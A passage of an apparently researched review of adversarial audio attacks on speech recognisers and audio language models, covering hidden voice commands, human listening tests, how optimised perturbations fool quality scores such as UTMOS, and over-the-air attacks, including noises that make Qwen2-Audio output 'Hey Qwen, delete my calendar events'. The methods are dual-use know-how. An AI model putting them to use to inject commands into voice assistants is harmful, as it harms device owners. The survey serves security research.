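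Online workers then transcribed the commands. They earned 11 cents per clip, plus 5 cents for a correct answer, and could replay the clips as often as they liked. They submitted 212 answers for the clean wake phrase and 153 for the mangled one. Nearly everyone transcribed the clean phrase perfectly, but the median answer for the mangled one was no closer to the real phrase, measured by phoneme edit distance, than a blank answer would have been.

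The median does not show how many listeners understood the whole phrase. The paper's appendix prints about 120 of the 153 answers, and nine of those are exactly right. Depending on the missing answers, between 6% and 27% of listeners recognised the whole phrase.

The clips were also unusually difficult. Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each and kept 105 between them, then narrowed the selection further, favouring clips that online listeners found hard. The experiment shows that such clips exist, but not how often mangling produces one.

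The gap between clean and mangled speech was smaller for the other commands, which Vaidya and colleagues attribute to their length and to clues from context. For the phone call, the gap was smaller partly because people misheard the clean recording too. Only two of the clean answers have all eleven digits right, because nearly everyone dropped at least one of the three fives in "15559876543". With the text message, many people who heard the mangled version still wrote "send text to" and the correct number, which would be enough for an owner to know what the phone was about to do. They often misheard the message itself, "how are you doing", as "right away" or "thank you".

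### A harder test, with a surprise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack a year later against an updated version of Google's recogniser. They put the loudspeakers about three metres from two phones and added noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall, with the commands 15 dB louder than the noise. Four of the researchers judged whether each of the listeners' transcripts conveyed the meaning of the command, without knowing which transcripts came from mangled speech.

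| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, mangled | People, normal | People, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only the first command, the wake phrase, fits the idea of speech that machines understand and people don't. Mangling it cut people's understanding to a quarter but did not measurably reduce recognition by the phones (38 successes in 40 trials, against 36 for the normal version). The wake phrase may be a special case, since manufacturers tune their devices to detect it. Mangling "turn on airplane mode" made it harder for both phones and people to recognize. The attack backfired with "call 911", because people understood the mangled version better than the normal one, and better than the phones did.

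The researchers had thought that their mangled "call 911" was unintelligible. They attribute the mistake to priming, which makes a phrase easier to hear in a garbled recording for people who already know it. But priming should have made the clip clearer to the researchers than to strangers, and strangers found it clearer than the researchers did. The researchers also suggest that "call 911" is so familiar to Americans that they recognised it from very little, which is more convincing. Under either explanation, people who make a distorted clip are poor judges of how it sounds to others.

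The result for the airplane mode command also depends on how the answers are scored. The researchers judged that 24% of listeners understood the mangled command. On a smaller set of answers, 47% of listeners got at least half of the phonemes right, which is possible without understanding the command.

### A command built from the machine's side

Carlini and colleagues obtained much more extreme results when they knew the recogniser's internal workings. They started with the phonemes that Sphinx had to detect and searched for sounds that would trigger them, rather than mangling a recording. They also kept each phoneme as short as possible. A phoneme in ordinary speech might last a dozen frames, but Sphinx often needed only four, and such shortening affects people's comprehension much more than Sphinx's. The command "Okay google, take a picture" lasted only 101 frames, or about one second.

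Sphinx recognised that command 82 of the 100 times it was played through a loudspeaker. People wrote 377 transcripts of commands made this way, and only one conveyed the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for a normal voice. Three-quarters of the attack transcripts shared no words with the command.

These figures come from conditions that favoured the machine. The loudspeaker stood half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no background noise, and the 32-hour search had used the same loudspeaker.

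A second experiment tested whether people heard the attack as speech. The researchers placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases and asked people to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to write anything for the middle part, and the researchers concluded that most listeners did not believe it was speech. But some listeners may have recognized it as a voice and left it out because they couldn't make out the words.

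### Ten recognisers and no listeners

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) looked for distortions that would work on many systems without any knowledge of their internals. They changed the waveform directly and combined four kinds of change:

- playing very short stretches of the recording backwards
- scrambling the phases
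- adding tones above the range that recognisers use
- speeding up the speech

The first two rely on the recogniser discarding phase information. Reversing a stretch of sound leaves the strength of every frequency in it unchanged, so it should have little effect on a recogniser that measures only strengths. In practice the match is only approximate, because each of the recogniser's frames contains many reversed stretches and the joins between them add new frequencies.

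The researchers tested ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify speakers. They produced about 20,000 distorted clips that the recognisers transcribed correctly. Their results table gives a 100% success rate for every phrase. This means they found at least one working clip for each phrase on each system they tested it on, not that every distorted clip worked.

They also found a limit to what the machines could recognise. Shorter reversed stretches sounded worse, and no recogniser correctly transcribed a clip with reversed stretches under one millisecond. (This pattern can't hold at every length, since reversing a single sample changes nothing.) Combined distortions reached the limit sooner, so a clip already near it could be sped up only a little more before recognition failed. Any advantage machines have over people therefore exists only within a certain range of distortion.

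Abdullah and colleagues did not test these clips on listeners, so it is uncertain whether people could understand them. They argued that an online test has too many uncontrolled variables, such as age, first language and headphones, and that established research on hearing already implied that their clips were unintelligible. The earlier studies weaken the first argument, because people from the same pool also transcribed normal speech, and poor headphones or an unfamiliar language would have lowered those scores too.

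The argument from hearing research has gaps too. The researchers expected loud tones above 8,000 Hz to mask the speech, but a sound masks lower frequencies poorly. By the masking formula given earlier, the threshold falls by 27 dB for every Bark below the masking tone, and 3,000 Hz is more than five Barks below 8,000 Hz. Such a tone could annoy or distract a listener, but it would hardly cover the words. The researchers also used the settings that produced their 20,000 clips to narrow them to fewer than ten, and suggest choosing the worst-sounding of those by ear, a kind of judgement that the "call 911" result gives reason to distrust.

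### Easier questions for listeners

Lepori and Firestone objected to how researchers had measured human understanding. Writing down an unfamiliar, garbled sentence is one of the hardest tasks for a listener. People often know more than they can report freely, and psychologists have long used forced-choice questions to reveal this partial knowledge.

They made new clips with the second, more extreme method from *Hidden Voice Commands*, using the original code. After their main experiments, they ran a supporting test and confirmed that people couldn't transcribe such clips. Listeners who heard each clip once got 0.6% right, against 97% for ordinary synthetic speech. Listeners who could replay the clips got 0% right, against 99.1% for ordinary synthetic speech.

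The main study had five experiments. The researchers recruited 100 new people for each and excluded those who failed attention or equipment checks. Every task had two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from the model used earlier for ABX scores, in which people either hear what they need or guess.

| Task | Correct | Trials in which people heard enough, if they guessed in the rest |
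|---|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when the other is the same clip reversed | 70.6% | 41% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| The same, with the choices hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% | 36% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

All five scores were well above what chance could explain. The first experiment gave a similar result (68.9%) with the five clips that Carlini and colleagues had published, so the new clips weren't simply easier than the old ones.

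The first two tasks require very little understanding. Reversed sound differs from normal sound in how it starts and dies away, and a listener could use that difference without recognising any words. The third and fourth tasks require recognising some words, though one may be enough. For example, anyone who catches "crying" in "It is no use crying over spilled" will choose "milk" over "medicine". These tasks also used the 20 phrases that people had most often classified correctly in the second experiment, so they overstate how well people would do with an average clip.

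The fourth experiment didn't show people the two choices beforehand, because seeing them might have helped people hear the phrase. People scored 69.8% after a single play, so such hints don't account for the result.

The sums were meant to test whether people understood a whole message. Lepori and Firestone considered whether people had heard only "plus" or "minus" and chosen the larger or smaller answer accordingly. When that strategy would have given the wrong answer, people were still right 67.8% of the time. Lepori and Firestone conclude that listeners understood essentially every word. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because someone who heard "six" and "two" but missed "minus" would know the answer was four or eight, and usually only one of those was among the choices. Still, people must often have heard at least two of the three words.

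Whether speech is "unintelligible" therefore depends on the task. People score zero when transcribing this kind of clip, yet they get usable information from it in perhaps a third of trials when choosing between two answers. The earlier comparison was also unequal, because a phone waiting for its wake phrase only has to decide whether it has heard that phrase, which is much closer to a forced choice than to open transcription. Giving people similarly narrow questions reduces the machine's apparent advantage but doesn't remove it, since Sphinx had to find the right words among all those in its dictionary.

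### Would a bystander notice?

The forced-choice results are weaker evidence about what a person would understand if they happened to be near a phone when a hidden command played. Lepori and Firestone told their listeners that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips. Unlike someone talking in a lift, these listeners were expecting speech, paid attention to each clip and could usually replay it.

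Even prepared listeners raised many false alarms. In the experiment with single clips, they labelled 63% of the forward clips as speech, but also 38.5% of the reversed ones. A phone owner equally ready to suspect strange noises would often check the phone for nothing, and might soon stop checking.

The test in which a hidden command was placed between two ordinary phrases is closer to everyday listening, because nobody pointed out the odd sound to the listeners. Most of them ignored it. But they were also transcribing, and the clear speech on either side gave them something better to listen to. To find out what a bystander notices, researchers would have to play a command once to people busy with something else, then ask whether they had heard a voice.

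However, a bystander may need much less than a full transcript to work out a command. Lepori and Firestone point out that a person who catches only "9-1-1" can guess what the phone is about to do. Real commands, like the sums Lepori and Firestone used, draw on a small set of familiar words, and these are easier to recognise for a person who knows what phones can do.

### Sounds that match inside a network

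Even without MFCCs, modern networks can also confuse a spoken word with a sound that people hear as noise. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. The equivalent for a network is a model metamer, a sound that produces nearly the same internal activity as a natural sound at a chosen stage.

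To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activity that a spoken word caused at that stage of the network. They then gradually adjusted white noise until it caused almost the same activity. They accepted the result only if the two activity patterns matched far more closely than those of random pairs of natural sounds, and if the network gave the same answer for the metamer as for the original word. No step in the procedure was meant to make the metamer hard for people to understand. If the network had been insensitive only to differences that people also miss, people would have recognised the word.

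Twenty people listened to two-second metamers of two networks trained to recognise words, and picked the middle word from a list of 793. Their recognition fell markedly for metamers made at the later stages, while the networks' own recognition stayed high. Feather and colleagues passed the sound to both networks through a model of the inner ear, chosen for its resemblance to human hearing. The mismatch therefore came from the trained layers, which had learned to discard differences that people need to recognise words, and not from a crude summary of the spectrum at the input.

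Metamers also transfer less well between systems than mangled commands do. Across the sound and vision networks in the study, metamers that people couldn't recognise were generally unrecognisable to other networks too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that others don't. The distortions of Abdullah and colleagues worked on many recognisers, presumably because those systems discarded similar information at the start. A sound that exploits the late stages of one network would be a poor choice for an attacker who doesn't know which network the target system uses.

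The study also found that the recognisability of a network's metamers is separate from its vulnerability to small perturbations, so a developer who fixes one problem can't assume the other is fixed too.

### The old commands on new recognisers

It is not known whether the hidden commands of 2015 to 2019 still work on the speech recognisers of 2025 and 2026. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* replayed older commands and found newer systems harder to fool, but that was in 2023. Lepori and Firestone tested the original 2016 clips on people, not on newer machines.

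There are reasons to expect either result. Many current recognisers receive a more detailed description of the sound than 13 numbers per frame. Whisper, for example, uses the energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands, depending on the version, so it can register differences that are missing from Sphinx's input. A clip that imitates speech only in the 13 coefficients may not resemble speech in this more detailed description. On the other hand, Whisper still discards phase, and its training on large amounts of varied audio may help it recover words from damaged speech.

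Vaidya and colleagues tuned each clip to the version of Google's recogniser that was running in 2015, so replaying the original files today would answer only part of the question. If they failed, it could mean that the weakness has gone or that exploiting it now takes different distortions. To find out which, researchers would have to mangle new commands for a current recogniser and test whether people can understand them.

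## Can an automatic quality score stand in for human listeners?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many papers on adversarial audio report an automatic score instead. A score can be a fair substitute for listeners when it is used to rank recordings with the same kind of noise. It becomes unreliable when it is used to compare recordings changed in different ways, and it can be badly wrong when the attacker has searched for sounds that score well.

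### What each score was built for

| Score | Needs the original? | What it predicts | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Yes | Quality of speech over a telephone | About 1 to 4.5, higher is better |
| STOI | Yes | How well people can understand the words | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| DNSMOS | No | Ratings of speech after noise removal | 1 to 5, higher is better |
| UTMOS | No | Ratings of synthetic speech | 1 to 5, higher is better |
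| Just-noticeable-difference metrics | Yes | Whether two recordings sound different | Distance from 0, lower is better |

PESQ is a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) describes a program that matches the two recordings in level and time, then compares them using a model of hearing. The matching removes the volume changes and short delays that distort SNR.

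The ITU designed PESQ for narrow-band telephone handsets and speech codecs. The original version assumes a handset that strongly weakens sound below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz, so a hiss at 5,000 Hz that is obvious over headphones could barely affect the score. The ITU's 2005 extension covers 50 to 7,000 Hz. In January 2024 the ITU deleted all versions of PESQ as out of date and referred users to its successor, P.863 (POLQA), but researchers still use PESQ.

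DNSMOS and UTMOS are neural networks that predict the average rating a panel of listeners would give. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) built DNSMOS to rank programs that remove background noise. They trained a small network on about 120,000 rated clips, made by running 600 noisy recordings through more than 200 such programs. When they averaged the results for each program, DNSMOS had a correlation of 0.93 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.78 for PESQ and 0.23 for a ratio closely related to SNR. It did worse on material unlike its training data, such as singing, where the first version's rank correlation with listeners was only 0.36.

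UTMOS was trained on synthetic speech from 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. It did very well in a 2022 competition for speech-quality predictors, where its ranking of systems correlated above 0.9 with listeners' ranking. *SAMOS* (2024) points out that the competition entry combined several models, whereas most people now use just one of its networks. The competition result therefore doesn't strictly apply to the version in common use.

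In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) asked listeners whether two recordings were exactly the same or different. To find the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a listener can hear, a program adjusted the strength of each change according to the listener's earlier answers, so that most questions fell close to that threshold. The changes included noise, echo, MP3 compression and clicks. The researchers collected about 55,000 answers and trained a network to assign larger distances to pairs that listeners heard as different.

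This is the closest of the five to what a study of faint perturbations needs. In a test with subtle high-frequency differences, the metric matched listeners' judgments of which of two recordings was closer to a reference 88% of the time. PESQ matched them 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But on a set of ordinary noises and distortions, PESQ scored 86% and the new metric 72%. *CDPAM* (2021), which introduced a successor, found that the metric needs many human judgments to work on unfamiliar kinds of change.

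### Clear words in audible noise

STOI, short for short-time objective intelligibility, splits the clean and altered recordings into 15 frequency bands and tracks how the level in each band rises and falls over windows of about 0.4 seconds. Apart from a scaling and clipping step, the score for one band and window is the correlation between the two sets of levels:

d = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

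Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the clean and altered levels at moment *i*, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The program averages *d* over all bands and windows. The resulting STOI value isn't a percentage of words understood, and the same value can correspond to different word scores in different listening tests.

Speech can have a high STOI score and still contain plainly audible noise. Suppose the speech in one band has levels of 10, 40, 20, 60 and 5, and an attacker adds a steady hiss with a level of 10. Energies add, so the levels become about 14, 41, 22, 61 and 11. The correlation between the clean and noisy levels, on which STOI is based, is 0.999 because the levels still rise and fall in the same pattern. But the SNR is about 11 dB, and at the last moment the hiss has twice the amplitude of the speech. (Real hiss fluctuates, which would lower the score somewhat.) STOI also discards moments when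 the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest point, so hiss in a silent pause, where people hear it best, barely affects the score.

Listeners make the same distinction in an ITU test procedure called P.835, where they rate the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021), in *DNSMOS P.835*, trained a new version of their network to predict all three ratings, with correlations of 0.94 for speech and 0.98 for background noise and overall quality. A voice under a steady hiss should get a high score for speech and a low one for background. If an attack adds such a hiss, a paper that reports only STOI, or only the speech score, would leave out the damage.

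### Scores against ratings of altered music

Researchers usually check a quality score by computing its rank correlation with listeners' ratings. The correlation is 1 if the score puts the recordings in the same order as listeners do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, asked 35 students to compare 60 five-second music clips with altered versions and rate the difference from 0 to 5. Some versions had added noise, at SNRs from 0 to 15 dB, and others had extra musical notes. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the L2 size of the change, 0.09 with its L∞ size and 0.01 with SNR.

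They then built their own measure, qDev. A program stretches the altered clip and the original in time to line them up, then calculates how much they differ in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses these four numbers to predict a rating. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the listeners' ratings.

That figure makes qDev look more accurate than it is, because the ratings came from the same study that supplied its training data. Its typical (root mean square) error was 0.39 points in that study. On new music altered by several attacks, the error rose to 0.64 points for 14 of the original listeners and 0.76 points for 15 new ones, which is still useful accuracy on a five-point scale. But when Duan and colleagues left the noise examples out of the training data, the errors grew to about 1.4 and 1.5 points,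 so a fitted measure can fail on kinds of change that were missing from its training data. *MAIA* (2025), a later study of attacks on music, raises a similar doubt about how well a measure based on subjective ratings will generalise.

Although SNR performed poorly, loudness was the most important of the four features in qDev, and removing it more than doubled the mean squared error.

### Scores against ratings of altered speech

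A later study, *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), separated the kinds of change. The researchers altered 90 speech clips, 30 with noise, 30 with environmental sounds such as wind or engines, and 30 by changing the pitch or speed. Thirty students rated each clip's similarity to its original from 1 to 7. The table gives the rank correlations without their signs, because a larger perturbation should go with a lower rating. NISQA is another network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech.

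| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Changed pitch or speed | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| L∞ size | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Measure fitted to these ratings | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

For noise, plain L2 size matched listeners' judgments better than any other measure, including the fitted one. Physical size seems to work well as long as the type of sound stays the same, but it fails for changes in pitch or speed.

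NISQA did worse on the whole collection than on any one kind of change. This can happen when a score ranks clips reasonably well within each group but is inaccurate between groups. Such a score is therefore least reliable for showing that a new attack sounds better than an older attack of a different kind.

NISQA's low figure for changed pitch and speed also matters for *SMACK*, Yu and colleagues' attack that alters a speaker's prosody, because they used NISQA to measure naturalness. The figure may not apply to *SMACK*, though, because Duan and colleagues' changes were much cruder, with pitch shifts of up to 25 semitones (about two octaves). Yu and colleagues also tested their altered clips on people, which is better evidence than either score.

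The table needs a cautious reading. Duan and colleagues trained the fitted measure on ratings from this study, which gave it an advantage. For noise, the SNR correlation of 0.40 is much lower than one would expect, since the paper reports that ratings of the noisy clips improved steadily as SNR rose. The rating scale also defined its ends by whether the speakers sounded alike, which is a natural question for attacks on speaker identification but isn't quite the same as distortion.

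### How good could a correlation be?

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, with 200 volunteers and 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks with six kinds of change, including noise, pitch shifts and compression of the loudness range, but did not optimise any of them to fool a model. Volunteers also heard two altered versions of the same clip and chose the one closer to the original. SNR had a correlation of 0.26 with these choices, and CDPAM, which was trained on speech, had a correlation of 0.22. The best existing measure, a distance between features from a music model called MERT, reached 0.44. The paper's own network reached 0.65, after training on the same six kinds of change.

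Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the listeners' ratings. Reddy and colleagues repeated a rating test on the same clips and found a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two sets of ratings for individual clips, although it exceeded 0.9 for averages over many clips. If the disagreement is random, a perfect predictor of the true average rating would correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with the individual-clip ratings from one such test. A correlation of 0.35 with individual ratings is therefore better than it looks, and a correlation of 0.95 may mean that the researchers averaged over many clips or tested the score on its own training data.

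### Moving UTMOS away from what people hear

*Attacking UTMOS*, published in June 2026, searched for recordings that a learned quality score gets wrong. It started with 30 clean LibriSpeech recordings that UTMOS scored between 4 and 5. One attack aimed to make a recording worse while keeping its score, and the other aimed to lower the score while keeping the recording close to the original.

Each search took 50 steps and changed either the samples directly, a spectrogram that a vocoder then turned into sound, or the compressed representation inside EnCodec, a neural audio codec. Nobody could rate the sound at every step, so distance from the starting point stood in for perceived damage.

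In the first direction, all three methods produced recordings with a low PESQ score and a UTMOS score close to the original's. The first step of the search on raw samples buried the speech in white noise, and both scores fell sharply. The search then adjusted the noise slightly until UTMOS recovered, while PESQ stayed low. The researchers heard severe damage in these recordings but didn't put them to a listening panel, so the evidence for this direction comes only from PESQ and their own listening.

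They did run a panel for the second direction. These are the average scores, with two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original:

| Recordings | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| Samples, strong penalty | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Samples, weak penalty | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
| Spectrogram, strong penalty | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
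| Spectrogram, weak penalty | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec, strong penalty | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec, weak penalty | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

With EnCodec and the strong penalty, listeners' ratings fell by about 1 point and UTMOS scores by 2.3. Listeners still rated these recordings 1.5 points higher than the ones with random noise, but UTMOS scored them lower. The attack caused this reversal even though it never achieved its stated goal of leaving the quality unchanged.

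PESQ scores correlated closely with the listeners' judgments (0.90 across clips). PESQ, an old telephone standard, did better than a newer network, probably because the search did not optimize against it. This agreement is weaker evidence that PESQ is reliable in the first direction, where the distortions were different and no panel checked them.

### When the attack optimises the score

An automatic score is evidence of sound quality because the two are usually correlated in ordinary recordings. It is weaker evidence when an attack optimises the score, because the optimisation can find audio that scores well but sounds bad to listeners.

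Even picking the best of many ordinary recordings weakens the link a little. Suppose that score and quality both follow bell curves with a correlation *r*. A recording whose score is *z* standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of

expected quality = *r* × *z*

standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.9, a recording chosen for a score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.7, and with a correlation of 0.4 it has only 1.2. The rest of its high score is the score's own error.

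A search that adjusts thousands of audio samples makes the score even less reliable, because it produces recordings unlike any used to measure its correlation with listeners' ratings. An *r* of 0.9 for synthetic speech is therefore almost no evidence that listeners would agree with the score for white noise that an optimiser has tuned to score well on UTMOS.

Duan and colleagues' measures may have held up better because their search had less freedom. Their music attack had to fool YouTube's copyright detector while minimising qDev, but it could only mix in the same notes played on other instruments. With seven instruments and weights in steps of a tenth, there are 8,008 possible mixes for each stretch of music, which leaves little room to find one that exploits a fault in the random forest. For hip-hop, qDev predicted a rating of 2.06, and the two groups of listeners gave 2.07 and 2.27.

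Duan and colleagues also compared the attacks by qDev at equal success rates. As success against YouTube rose from 20% to 80%, the qDev of their own attack rose from 1.64 to 2.53, and the qDev of an attack limited by ordinary perturbation size rose from 2.70 to nearly 4. This comparison alone is circular, because only their own attack was designed to lower qDev. The listeners' ratings make the claim credible. For classical music, the new listeners rated the difference at 1.61 for Duan and colleagues' attack and 2.91 for the size-limited one.

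A similar check of the speech measure used 45 new listeners. They ranked three attacks in the same order as the measure did, and rated Duan and colleagues' attack slightly better than predicted.

The same reasoning applies to any quantity in an attack's objective, including a computed masking threshold. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* penalises sudden jumps in the speech features and extra energy above 6,000 Hz. Low values on both measures would show that the penalty worked, but a harsh noise at 3,000 Hz could still score low on the second. PESQ also stops being an independent check on an attack if researchers generate 50 versions and publish the one with the best PESQ score.

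Switching to a second network isn't always enough, because networks trained on similar ratings may share weaknesses. *Attacking UTMOS* avoided using DNSMOS or NISQA as its reference because they might be fragile in the same way.

### What an evaluation should report

A reader needs the physical size of the perturbation first, with the formula, the amplitude scale and separate figures for speech and pauses.

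The paper should then report a perceptual score that was not used to make or choose the sounds. It should name the exact version, since narrow-band and wideband PESQ cover different frequencies, and give the scores for the original recordings and for random noise of the same size as the perturbation. Without these for comparison, a DNSMOS of 3.2 could mean a damaged recording or one that was poor to begin with. STOI can support a claim that people still understand the words, but not a claim that they hear no noise.

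Researchers still need a listening test to find out whether people notice the attack. The test should include unaltered clips and the same altered clips they played to the model. Several people should hear each clip, because individual ratings vary so much.

Finally, the results should be broken down by the loudness of the recordings, because automatic scores treat loudness differently. PESQ adjusts the level before comparing, whereas Reddy and colleagues deliberately left volume differences in DNSMOS because people rate quiet clips lower. Averaging over all recordings can also mislead with human data. For example, the overall score of 81% in Vadillo and Santana's ABX test does not show the wide gap between quiet and loud recordings.

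## What forces an attacker to use more distortion?

The smallest perturbations in the literature came from attackers who knew the recogniser's weights and fed the audio file directly into it, with no defence in the way. An attacker who has to play the sound across a room, fool an unfamiliar model or get past a defence usually needs a larger perturbation.

Direction explains much of the cost. For any recording, a recogniser has one direction in which a small change of fixed energy does the most damage. In the linear approximation, a perturbation at an angle φ to that direction has only cos φ times the effect. To make up for this, the attacker has to increase its size by

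−20 log₁₀(cos φ) decibels

which is 6 dB at 60 degrees. Suppose one perturbation has to work under K different conditions, such as K rooms or K models, and their most damaging directions are all at right angles to one another. The best compromise has cos φ = 1/√K for each of them, so the extra cost is 10 log₁₀ K, or 10 dB for ten conditions and 20 dB for a hundred. Real rooms resemble one another, and so do real recognisers, so the actual cost should be lower.

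### What a room does to a perturbation

When a loudspeaker plays an altered recording, a microphone across the room receives

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

Here n is the noise in the room and h is the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click. The star stands for convolution, in which each sample produces its own copy of that pattern and the copies add up.

Even one echo can change the relative strengths of a perturbation's frequency components. Suppose an echo arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound, at half its amplitude. A component at 1,000 Hz completes exactly ten cycles in that time, so the echo reinforces it and raises its amplitude by half. A component at 1,050 Hz completes ten and a half, so the echo opposes it and halves its amplitude. Two components that the attacker made equal now differ by a factor of three, and the pattern changes again if somebody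 moves the phone. *ClearMask* (2025), a study of ways to protect recordings from voice cloning, attributes the frequent failure of faint perturbations in real rooms to such reverberation. Turning up the volume raises the perturbation above the room noise, but it also raises the carrier and the echoes by the same amount.

Timing is another difficulty, because the attacker can't predict when the recogniser will start cutting the sound into frames. An attacker who plays noise while somebody else is talking also can't line it up with the words. In an experiment in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, a perturbation raised one recogniser's word error rate to 193%, but the same perturbation shifted in time produced a rate of only 14%, close to the 10% for random noise of equal energy.

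Attackers respond by simulating many conditions during the search and minimising the average loss:

(1/K) Σ ℓ(f(h_k ∗ (x + δ) + n_k), t)

where t is the target text and each k is a different simulated room. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made short noises that caused the audio language model Qwen2-Audio to output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". As files, the noises worked in every trial, even when no sample exceeded 0.01 on the −1 to 1 scale. For playback through the air, the researchers changed the search so that it shifted the noise in time at random, added other noise, and blanked out random patches of the spectrum.

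When Ettenhofer and colleagues allowed for room echo, the SNR fell by 7 dB for their ordinary attack and by 3.5 dB for their masked attack. By the formula above, about five unrelated conditions would produce the first drop and about two would produce the second, so the rooms they simulated must have had a good deal in common.

In physical tests on AI agents that take audio input, *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) found that average attack success fell gradually as the sound came from further to the side of the microphone. Some combinations of model and attack still succeeded about half the time at 90 degrees.

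### When hiding the noise made it sturdier

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, found that perturbations that had to stay quiet were less fragile in a room, contrary to what one would expect. The attack tried to make the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 output a chosen phrase. At every step, the search simulated more than 700 rooms, the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, and random time shifts. It also penalised energy above the masking threshold. The weight of this penalty began at zero and rose a little each time the recogniser output the chosen phrase in every simulated room.

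Protopopov then played each finished sound ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. None of the sounds made with a penalty weight of zero ever produced the exact phrase. The table compares them with sounds made at a weight of 0.15.

| Left out of the simulation | Phoneme error rate, weight 0 | Phoneme error rate, weight 0.15 | Exact phrase, weight 0.15 | Computing time, weight 0 and 0.15 |
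|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.03 | 40% | 1.0 and 11.5 hours |
| Frequency range of the equipment | 0.20 | 0.06 | 20% | 1.4 and 8.2 hours |
| Time shifts | 0.55 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.5 and 5.0 hours |
| Rooms | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0% | 0.3 and 1.1 hours |

Each cell is based on a single sound, and a difference of four successes in ten could be due to chance. But phoneme errors fell sharply in every row that included simulated rooms, so the improvement is probably real.

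It is less certain that the masking caused this. The sounds with a higher weight on the masking penalty also had up to twelve times as much computing, and the search had to succeed in all 700 rooms again before each increase in the weight. A long search with no masking penalty might have done just as well, but Protopopov doesn't report one.

The masked sounds were less noticeable but still sounded like noise. Protopopov had hoped to reach a weight of 1, but the number of steps grew exponentially with the weight, and 10,000 steps took just over two days. Protopopov didn't use a listening panel, and without an SNR for each sound we can't tell how much smaller the masked perturbations were.

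### Changes that travel like speech

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a much larger effect over the air, but its goal was easier because any transcription error counted. Its attack alters learned features of speech and rebuilds the whole waveform with a vocoder. The researchers played 100 altered English sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them on smartphones facing it, and measured a word error rate of 78.23%. Unaltered sentences played the same way had a rate of 7.45%, so the equipment and the room caused few errors by themselves.

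When the researchers attacked a different set of recordings as files, the error rate was 75.43%, so the room seems to have barely weakened the attack. A likely reason is that the altered features come out as slightly different speech sounds, and loudspeakers and phones preserve speech well. But the test covered only one indoor setting at a fixed volume, and the researchers call it preliminary.

The automatic quality scores of the files were close to those of the originals:

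| Score | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 3.07 | 2.95 |
| NISQA | 3.71 | 3.53 |
| UTMOS | 3.76 | 3.59 |

The researchers used these scores to choose the strength of the attack, so the scores are not an independent check. Ten volunteers, whose judgments are better evidence, heard no difference in 86% of pairs of original and altered clips, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of altered clips played alone. When they transcribed the altered clips, their word error rate was 5.47%. The researchers report no result for pairs of identical clips, but Qin and colleagues' listeners called only 85% of such pairs identical, so 86% may be about the highest result to expect from this kind of test.

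Here too, a penalty meant to protect sound quality seemed to help the attack. Removing it entirely lowered both the error rate and the quality. The researchers suggest that the penalty steers the search towards sounds the vocoder can produce well. But weakening the penalty raised the error rate slightly, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

### Attacking a model through a stand-in

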